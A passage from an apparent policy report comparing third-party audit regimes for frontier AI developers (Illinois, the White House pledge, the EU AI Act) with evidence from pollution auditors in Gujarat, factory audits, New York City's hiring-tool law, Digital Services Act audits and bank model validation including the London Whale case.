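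The pledge is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. It was a stopgap while Congress was at an impasse over federal AI legislation, and no federal audit requirement backed it. The text leaves room for one, since it suggests that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". The companies were already taking or had previously promised some of these measures, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

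The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after its AI task force met with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

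Oddly, the companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls have to exist. An auditor who arrives early can criticise a weak design before the company commits to it, which may be very useful. But the auditor will not have a long run of records to sample, so an audit completed early in 2027 could reveal little about whether the new controls work in practice.

### The European Union

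The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. In most of the sensitive areas the Act lists, including hiring, education and credit scoring, developers do this themselves, with no outside review.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. A notified body, which is a private or public assessor approved by a national authority, must assess these systems unless the developer has fully applied official EU standards or specifications. Developers who have done so may assess their systems themselves. AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through the assessor for that kind of product. The AI Act's duties for high-risk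 systems take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

The hospital's urgency model would need an outside assessment because it is a medical device. The AI Act accepts self-assessment for emergency patient triage, but EU medical-device law normally requires a notified body to assess software that guides treatment decisions. A similar model that ranked job applicants would not need an outside assessment.

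Like an auditor in Illinois, a notified body works for a developer that chose and pays it, but it has much stronger rights. It can examine training and test data, demand further tests or run its own, and inspect the trained model if other methods cannot settle the question. It can also refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate, and the developer cannot lawfully sell the system without a certificate. To guard against the shopping around that Bolton and colleagues found in credit ratings, the Act requires applicants to declare that they have not applied to another notified body for the same system, and requires notified bodies to inform one another of refusals.

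None of this applies to general-purpose models as such. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk", must evaluate their models and reduce the risks, but they do not need certification. The details are in a 2025 Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories also agree to allocate responsibility for risk internally. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the Code specifies when independent assessment is required. In general, signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or unless they searched early and found nobody suitable.

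The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a company that would prefer no evaluator little reason to search hard for one. The Code also asks that evaluators get access adequate for the task, and a developer and an evaluator may disagree about whether that includes the model's internal workings or a version without safeguards.

The European Commission backs the Code, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Unlike in the usual arrangement, the developer neither picks these experts nor decides whether to let them in. The Commission can then require safeguards, restrict a model's availability, or have the developer withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,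 whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, about a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

The Commission supervises general-purpose models, but companies don't need its approval to release them. It therefore has to notice a problem, gather evidence and act while people are already using the model. This may be soon enough for a flaw that becomes apparent gradually.

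### Who can stop a release

| Text | Who picks and pays the assessor | Access owed | What becomes public | Who can penalise the developer | Who outside can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Developer | Materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Summary and redacted report | Attorney general | Nobody, under the Act |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No audit required | None | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Attorney general | No prior approval needed |
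| White House pledge | Company picks; payment not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Nobody | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, where a notified body is required | Developer | Documents and data, and the trained model if necessary | No full report | National authorities | Notified body, by refusing a certificate; national authorities |
| EU rules and Code for the most capable general-purpose models | Developer, except for experts whom the Commission appoints | Adequate for the task; the Commission can demand more | Summaries where necessary | European Commission | European Commission, by restricting or withdrawing the model |

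The American texts mostly strengthen the first and third of the four steps, access and reporting, and leave action to the company. Illinois comes closest to requiring a licence. From 2027, no large developer may operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers details such as ownership and contact information, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day. A developer that met these requirements could continue releasing models even after a damning audit report.

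Such a report might still have consequences. Customers and investors can read the published version, and the attorney general can sue a company that fails to follow its own framework. The Act also prohibits materially false statements about compliance, so a company that kept advertising its good practice after a bad report would take a legal risk. But these pressures work slowly, and the audit is annual and isn't tied to launches. A developer that releases several models a year could launch and replace one before an auditor had examined the decision to launch it.

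There are reasons not to give every auditor a veto. When a notified body can block a product worth billions, its client has a very strong reason to put pressure on it. Both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals can do harm, and a refusal can keep a useful medical product from patients. Under the European rules for general-purpose models, evaluators examine the models and a public authority decides, so the authority does not depend on the developer for its next contract. This works only if the evaluators' findings reach the authority promptly and in enough detail to act on. The Illinois rules on redaction look weakest on this point.

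### Should audits be mandatory?

Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The basic argument for a mandate is that a company can decline a voluntary audit, narrow its questions, or end the arrangement after an unwelcome report, and the companies most in need of an audit have the most reason to do so. A legal duty removes the choice to go without an audit. It also prevents careless developers from avoiding costs that their careful rivals bear.

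Supporters add that outsiders cannot check most safety claims, because the evidence is confidential and takes expertise to interpret. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), outside assessment should reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that an internal review may lack. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) cites as precedent the long use of assurance in aviation and pharmaceuticals, where people accept that a manufacturer's own claims are not enough.

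The Transparency Coalition prefers a comparison with accounting. Audit firms stake their reputation on a company's accounts, and Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the books of Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Andersen's collapse gave other auditors a reason to be careful, but Enron's audits were mandatory and its investors still lost their money. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect audit firms and by restricting the other services they could sell to companies they audited. Mandatory audits needed these further rules for auditors, and Illinois has not yet written such rules for AI.

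Many critics of mandates object to their timing. There are few qualified assessors, and *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many of them as small and at risk of depending financially on the companies they evaluate. If six large developers all need an auditor by the end of the year, some may end up with firms that are experienced with checklists but know little about frontier models. Supporters reply that nobody will train for a profession without customers, and that a law with a delayed start creates demand and gives firms time to prepare. Illinois allowed nearly 18 months. Governments can also help build capacity. The European policy research group interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators and public bodies to fund the market through grants and competitions. The supporters' reply is reasonable as long as the delay is used to train people.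 If the shortage persists in 2028, developers will easily be able to blame it for weak audits.

A related objection is that auditors have no settled standards to apply. Illinois asks for audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase with a well-understood meaning for financial accounts but hardly any for the safety of frontier models. The Center for Democracy and Technology considers it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and sees little agreement about which risks matter most. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) similarly argues that access alone does not make an evaluator's results useful.

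This objection is much stronger against some audits than others. Nobody can yet certify that a frontier model is safe, and if a law required it, auditors would either refuse or give false reassurance. But an auditor can use company documents to establish whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether the results were complete before launch, and whether the person in charge approved exceptions. The Illinois audit consists largely of ordinary audit questions like these, so it is more feasible than its critics suggest, but it also reveals less about the model than its name may lead the public to believe.

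An audit more easily becomes a ritual, however, when the question it addresses is narrower. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools and appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center sets out eight conditions for effective assessment and warns that a badly built system could overlook the most important ways risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The last is the most worrying, because a company could cite a clean but shallow audit in court or in a sales pitch. Supporters fairly answer that a bad audit law is a reason to write a better one, but in saying so they accept that an audit requirement alone achieves little, as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted.

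Cost is a weaker objection for the companies that these laws cover. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, that would be 1% of annual revenue for a developer at the Illinois threshold and 0.025% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The burden would be much heavier for a small firm, which is a reason to keep the threshold high or scale the audit to the risk. A developer could also have to pay repeatedly for much the same work if several states had slightly different rules. Illinois tries to reduce this duplication by letting developers comply through a federal rule, if one exists that requires comparable audits and the state recognises it as equivalent. A voluntary pledge might not qualify.

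If a thorough audit costs $5 million and the fine for not having one is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, it would be cheaper to skip the audit and pay the fine. Concern for its reputation will probably stop a well-known company from doing so openly. But the company could still buy a $500,000 audit that satisfies the wording of the Act, and the low fines offer little help to an auditor who insists on more.

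Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors under the White House accord. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but others without that interest have similar doubts. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), objects that safety claims for AI rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit assessors and fund their work.

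Evaluators have also tried to regulate themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions for independence, called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) considers them full of loopholes, saying that they do not cover recent employment at the developer, past consulting or pending job offers, and do not require disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman is a harsh critic who regards the evaluations as captured, but the Forum could close these gaps because they are specific.

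Bak-Coleman, like Brundage and colleagues, also points out that evaluators depend on the developer for access to its next model. This problem is harder to fix with a code of conduct. A statutory right of access, as in Illinois, helps only the auditor the developer has hired that year, so auditors would still fear losing the next engagement. That fear would largely disappear if a public body or a clearinghouse assigned the auditors and paid them from a common fund. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its Act, and a future amendment could fund the audits with a similar levy.

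## Field studies of third-party auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a common fund of this kind on pollution auditors. The organisation under audit almost always chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. When Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported the experiment in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Working with the state's environmental regulator, they changed the auditee-pays arrangement for about half of the eligible plants in two industrial regions and compared them with the rest.

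### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an annual audit. The plant hires a private auditor, who visits three times, measures what its chimney and waste pipe discharge, and sends a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules required auditors to have relevant degrees and to renew their certification every two years. Auditors could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for a false report. The Board could close a plant that submitted no audit and cut off its water and electricity.

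Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Given that gap, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, and ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010. For the plants in the new system, it changed four things:

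1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spot.
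4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants that had kept the old system. The auditors there did not expect this, so the comparison shows how they normally worked. They reported 7% of their soot and dust readings as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Real emissions were much more spread out, which suggests that the auditors made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

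The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore did not come from attracting more honest firms. However, auditors in the new system still reported suspiciously many soot and dust readings just under the limit.

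About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

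Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the Board punishes plants. The Board threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit. An honest report therefore put mainly the worst polluters at risk of these penalties, and those were the plants that cleaned up, as the arithmetic of the four steps would predict.

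The experiment cannot show which part of the package caused the results, because plants in the new system received the first three parts together and the bonus a year later. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants in the old system when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus may have mattered, but something else could have changed in the same months. The parts probably also depend on one another. Without repeat readings, auditors could simply keep a higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks. A government that copied only the central fund could not count on the same results.

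The scheme lasted two years, and if it ran longer, the people who repeat the readings might start to collude with the auditors. The reform also did nothing about plants that avoided audits. Around 30% of plants submitted no report in a typical year under either system, despite the threat of closure.

### Factory auditors and who pays them

Evidence from other industries is weaker in design but much broader. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits in which auditors visited the factories of nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide to check them against a code of conduct. According to the researchers' summary, auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also recorded fewer when the team had visited that supplier before, had less training or experience, or was all male.

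These auditors were not randomly assigned, so the differences have more than one possible explanation. A supplier that pays for its own audit may be better run than one whose customer insists on paying. A team that returns to a factory may find fewer violations because the factory corrected those from the first visit. There were no repeat readings to separate leniency from real improvement. Still, the payment result agrees with the one from Gujarat, even though the auditors, industries and countries were different.

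The findings on training concern how well auditors detect violations, which the Gujarat experiment hardly addressed because measuring pollution is routine for a competent technician. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), an earlier account of the factory study, reports that auditors with more training in auditing found significantly more violations, but those with higher academic qualifications did not. If this holds for AI, a doctorate in machine learning may be poor preparation for auditing unless the person also learns how to sample records and question staff.

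### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires employers that use AI tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, post it publicly and tell candidates about the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law and its regulations do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An employer may also leave certain periods of past data out of the audit, as long as it discloses the choice.

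A more basic weakness is that nobody outside a company can easily tell whether the law applies to it. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer makes the first assessment of whether its own software does so. If a retailer's website shows no audit, the retailer may be breaking the law, using no such tool, or using one only as a minor aid that the law doesn't cover, so researchers cannot calculate the compliance rate by counting published audits.

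The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had the same difficulty, particularly in identifying breaches where employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The breaches are unproven, but the difference is too large for interpretation alone to explain.

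DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because applicants often do not know that software has screened them. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

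If the law also required every large employer to declare which hiring tools it uses and why it considers any of them exempt, a missing audit would be much easier to interpret. This simple addition would help more than better complaint handling. The Illinois audit duty largely avoids the problem because it covers only a handful of well-known developers.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act provides the largest collection of public audit reports on companies that run AI systems. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that reach about a tenth of the EU's population each month. Article 37 requires these services to commission an independent audit every year. The auditors must assess, among other things, recommender systems, the AI models that select what each user sees. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services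 in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so the same kind of audit will apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

The platform picks and pays the auditor, but it cannot pick one that sold it other services in the previous twelve months, keep the same one for more than ten years in a row, or tie the fee to the result. For each legal requirement, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative, unless it lacks the evidence to give an opinion. If an opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes and the platform publishes a reply. The Commission also receives the reports.

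The first 19 audit reports appeared in late 2024, and the accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG wrote 17 of them. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* notes that many of these firms already had business relationships with the platforms. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) counts the verdicts for each service, and the table gives the counts for seven services.

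| Service | Auditor | Requirements met | Partly or not met | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Holistic AI | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| YouTube | EY | 62 | 3 | 0 |
| Facebook | EY | 47 | 5 | 14 |
| TikTok | KPMG | 53 | 11 | 6 |
| AliExpress | KPMG | 40 | 19 | 19 |
| X | FTI Consulting | 72 | 9 | 2 |
| Booking.com | Deloitte | 33 | 17 | 30 |

Across all 19 services, auditors found that platforms fell short in 132 of 1,195 verdicts, or 11%, and gave no verdict on another 110 requirements. Using the online retailer Zalando's own methods and internal data, Deloitte got different numbers from those Zalando had published. LinkedIn had no inventory of the systems behind its transparency report, so its auditors could not check the report. The audits thus showed that even legally required disclosures were often unreliable.

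The positive verdicts are harder to trust. Most auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own documents and processes and did little independent testing. Few systematically compared a platform's transparency report with its entries in the Commission's public database of moderation decisions, an obvious way to find inconsistencies. Holistic AI found that Wikipedia had complied with a duty to use official reporting templates, although the rules establishing those templates had not yet come into force.

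### The same rule, different tests

Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) had to give "reasonable assurance", a positive confirmation that something is correct, but the law sets few benchmarks for what counts as correct. Platforms defined some of the benchmarks themselves, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, concludes that an audit's value depends on which firm conducts it and how that firm defines the key terms.

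Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how EY and KPMG audited the same duties at four platforms. One duty is to let users change how the recommender system selects content. At YouTube, EY's auditors changed the settings and checked whether the recommendations changed. At Facebook and Instagram, EY's auditors checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach, which does not show whether it works. KPMG's auditors at TikTok wrote that they lacked evidence to tell whether the setting had worked properly throughout the audit period, and gave a negative conclusion.

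Another duty forbids platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Meta's auditors interpreted this as referring to the age users had stated, so a twelve-year-old who claimed to be twenty counted as an adult. The YouTube report describes a successful check of how the system distinguishes adults from minors but gives neither the method nor an error rate. The auditors reached a positive conclusion in both reports.

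Solarova and colleagues find that auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence tended to give negative conclusions, while auditors who made unsupported claims gave positive ones. The pattern is weak because it rests on only four reports, two of them nearly identical. The researchers also saw only the public versions, and confidential annexes may contain better tests. But if the pattern holds more widely, platforms would have an incentive to hire auditors who ask few questions about the evidence.

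### What the platforms changed

Two of the main duties in the Digital Services Act are to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public health. Most auditors treated these duties as procedural and checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessments. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that FTI Consulting was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on these duties. FTI found, for example, that X, formerly Twitter, had not properly examined how its recommender system contributed to the risks. X is also the clearest case of a platform reacting to a critical auditor.

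X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission was already investigating the same matters and might reach a different view. For the second round of audits, X replaced FTI with BDO. BDO withheld conclusions where the Commission was investigating, as an industry group it belongs to advises auditors to do. Of the 19 platforms in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second.

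DeAngelo described this pressure in financial auditing, and here it arose at a platform already under close official scrutiny. Auditors have reasons to withhold an opinion, since the Commission may have evidence they have not seen, and a finding that contradicts the Commission's could expose them to legal claims. But the practice leaves no auditor's opinion on the questions where officials suspect a breach. FTI was not reliably strict either. It found that X gave researchers adequate access to public data, although the Commission had reached the opposite preliminary view.

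Audit opinions were more favorable in the second round. KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, calculates that the share of negative opinions on individual requirements fell from 11% to 6%, while the share of fully positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. The platforms may have improved, but changes in what was counted could also explain the difference. The shares add up to 100%, so they evidently leave out requirements on which auditors gave no opinion. If an auditor moves from a negative opinion to none, the overall results improve even if the platform has changed nothing. Four services also had their first audits in this round, so the two rounds cover different sets of services.

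The overall opinions barely distinguish between platforms. Of the 21 reports available in early December 2025, 19 had a negative overall opinion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). A few failed requirements were enough for a negative opinion, so a platform could correct most of its failures and still receive another negative opinion the next year.

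More substantial changes appeared in the third round, which platforms were still publishing in December 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that most companies now compare their child-protection measures with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. Snapchat, for instance, added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. Google added risks from people's use of AI to think about suicide. These changes to risk assessments don't show whether children are safer. The Commission's guidelines also did more than the auditors to bring about the change on child protection.

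Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that users would move to less safe alternatives. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. An auditor can evidently stand by its finding when a paying client disagrees, but the client can leave the problem unfixed until the Commission acts.

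### Pollution has an agreed measure

In Gujarat, two teams could measure the same chimney by the same method and compare the results with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. That made it possible to prove that auditors were making up readings, to pay them for accuracy and to see whether plants became cleaner. None of this is possible yet for much of AI safety, because two competent assessors may disagree about whether a recommender system harms children or whether a frontier model would help a terrorist, and a second opinion does not establish who is right.

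Auditors can still measure some properties of AI systems almost as well as they can measure soot. A second team can recalculate published statistics, as Deloitte did at Zalando, or count how often the hospital's urgency model ranks older patients with sepsis too low. It can also repeat a test on a saved copy of the same model, which is easier than remeasuring a chimney after its emissions have changed. Repeat checks could therefore work for the factual parts of an AI audit, such as whether a developer ran the tests it reported and whether the scores are correct.

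Auditors should be paid for accuracy only on the parts of an audit where assessors can establish the right answer, because doing so elsewhere would be risky. If the bonus depends on agreement with a second assessor and neither has a good measure, both do best by following a conventional checklist. An auditor who found a new kind of flaw that the second assessor had missed would lose money.

Representative sampling is also harder with AI. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day. Similarly, a platform could give auditors a different version of its system from the one most users see. Platforms also change their systems constantly. Repeated tests at unannounced times would help with both problems.

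### Alternatives to auditee-pays

Auditor rotation is the most modest reform, and the factory study gives it some support. But Gujarat already limited auditors to three years at a plant, and its audits were still badly corrupted. X's change of auditor, a rotation of sorts, made its audit less informative. Rotation is therefore useful mainly when someone other than the client chooses the next auditor.

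Buyers could pay instead, as some do in supply chains. A hospital considering an urgency model wants to know about its flaws before signing, and several hospitals could share the cost of one audit. But each would prefer to let the others pay, and a hospital that has already bought the model may not welcome bad news. Buyers also have little reason to pay for evidence about harm to outsiders. A company that uses a chatbot for customer service gains almost nothing from learning whether the underlying model could help somebody build a weapon.

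Auditors could also work for the state. Solarova and colleagues list publicly funded audit bodies among the options neglected in the debate. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a related arrangement under Britain's Online Safety Act, in which a "skilled person" writes a report to help the regulator, Ofcom, investigate a possible breach or understand a service's risks. The regulator then sets the agenda. But public inspectors have weaknesses too. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because inspections seemed to have failed, and New York's department missed breaches that another public body found in the same companies. Governments also struggle to match AI companies' salaries.

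Outsiders can test some systems without a contract or the company's cooperation. Solarova and colleagues propose automated accounts that imitate users, such as a teenager who watches certain videos, and record which advertisements they are shown. Testers can repeat this every week. The method can test behaviour that users see, but it cannot reveal a frontier model's internal safeguards or pre-release test results. Its advocates are researchers who develop such tools, though the logic of the method does not depend on their interest in it.

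The Gujarat package has the best evidence behind it, though that evidence comes from one experiment in one industry. It would need changes for frontier AI, where random assignment means little if only a few firms are competent and some of them have worked for the developer. A public body that assigned the auditors would first have to exclude those with conflicts. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, as they clearly would in frontier AI. The flat fee would have to cover serious technical work, because even an assigned auditor could produce an empty audit if the fee were too low.

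Such a scheme would probably cost little compared with the harm it could prevent. In Gujarat, the researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. No comparable estimate is possible for frontier AI. But the benefit in Gujarat depended on a regulator that had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Under the Illinois law, an equally honest auditor could trigger at most a lawsuit and a fine.

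## Bank records: model validators and risk officers

US bank supervisors have long expected some bank employees to have the power to restrict a model's use, which the Illinois auditor lacks. Banks have used statistical models for decades to decide who gets a loan, price investments and estimate losses, and no industry has a longer record of independent model validation. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, set out how banks should validate their models in guidance known as SR 11-7. A shorter text, SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026.

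### What a bank's validators do

Suppose a bank has a model that estimates how likely each mortgage borrower is to default within a year. Under the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), validation of this model would have three elements.

One part of validation is assessing a model's conceptual soundness. Validators read the developers' documentation, ask why they chose these variables, and check whether the data resemble the bank's own borrowers. They also change the inputs slightly to see how the output changes. If a borrower's estimated risk jumps from 2% to 9% when income falls by ten dollars, the model is unstable.

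Ongoing monitoring starts when the bank begins to use the model. The validators confirm that its input data are still accurate, that nobody has altered the code without approval, and that staff use it for its intended purpose. They compare its estimates with a benchmark, such as credit bureau data. They also study overrides, cases where loan officers disregard the model. If the officers' judgements regularly turn out better than the model's, it probably needs rebuilding.

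The remaining element, outcomes analysis, compares the estimates with what happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect about 20 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, and 31 or more defaults would occur by chance about once in a hundred years. But a recession hits many borrowers at once, so 31 defaults could be due to a flawed model or a recession. The supervisors accepted that such tests do not always give a clear answer and asked banks to use several.

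The supervisors expected banks to review every model at least once a year. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank could use the model only under very tight constraints, or not at all, until it had resolved them.

### Effective challenge

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is effective challenge. Under the guidance, this critical review depends on validators' incentives, competence and influence. Validators have better incentives if they did not build the model, do not use it, and are paid for the quality of their reviews. To be competent, they need to understand both the mathematics and the business in which the bank uses the model. Their influence comes from explicit authority, rank and the backing of senior managers.

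These conditions correspond closely to the last three of the four steps. Competence helps validators detect a flaw, good incentives lead them to report it, and influence gets somebody to act. The guidance dealt with access by making a "model owner" in the business unit responsible for giving validators all the information they needed. The model owner was also accountable for the model's use and performance. Separate control staff had the authority to restrict its use. They could let a model run before validation was complete, but only temporarily and with safeguards such as deadlines.

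The Federal Reserve and OCC also said that a pattern of cases where the bank had changed a model, or its use, because of validation would show that validators had influence. Few official texts on oversight come so close to a test of actual control. An examiner could ask for the last ten serious findings and what the bank did about each. Few changes might only mean that the models were good, so the examiner should also ask how many serious flaws the validators found.

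### Validating a vendor's model

Like the hospital with its urgency model, many banks buy models whose sellers keep the code and training data secret. The supervisors expected banks to validate these models too, and set out how to do so without seeing the code or training data.

Before buying, the bank asks the vendor for evidence of how it developed the model, test results, and a frank account of where the model works badly. It also finds out whose data the vendor used, because a model built on borrowers in large cities may suit a rural bank poorly. Because the bank cannot inspect the code, it relies more on other tests. It scores invented applicants who differ in only one respect to learn what affects the score, and compares the model's scores with those of a second model. If the bank adjusts the product, it documents and justifies each adjustment. Once the model is in use, the bank compares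 the vendor's estimates with its own customers' defaults. It also needs a plan in case the vendor withdraws the product or goes out of business.

Comparing a model's predictions with outcomes can show that the model is failing without showing why. It also misses some errors altogether. A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, so a model that wrongly rejects good borrowers can pass every such comparison. Missing data also makes it hard to test how a model handles rare events, since a bank may have no record of how the model performed in a severe recession.

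The approach is even harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model. A mortgage model takes a few dozen inputs and returns a number, but a chatbot can take and return any text, so testers can cover only a tiny part of what it might do. The vendor may also update the model without the bank's involvement. A bank can still test the model on its intended task, such as summarising complaints, and repeat the tests after each update. To do this, it needs the vendor to announce updates, which the contract can require.

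### The London Whale

Nine months after SR 11-7 was issued, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, put a flawed risk model through its internal review. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts, and one trader became known as the London Whale because the positions were so large. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the events in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012 and lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

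JPMorgan limited the traders' risk using value-at-risk (VaR), which the bank defined as the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012, the office exceeded its own VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The traders could have sold some positions, but the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, instead approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million while the office hurried to replace its VaR model, on the grounds that the old one overstated the risk. The bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the traders, approved the new model at the end of the month. The office's VaR immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and gave the traders room to buy more.

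JPMorgan's management task force examined the model in a 2013 report. The developer worked for the investment office and had never built a VaR model before. Staff ran the calculations by copying and pasting figures between spreadsheets. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation gives 10/105, or 9.5%, and the faulty one gives 10/210, or 4.8%. The error made markets look half as volatile as they were.

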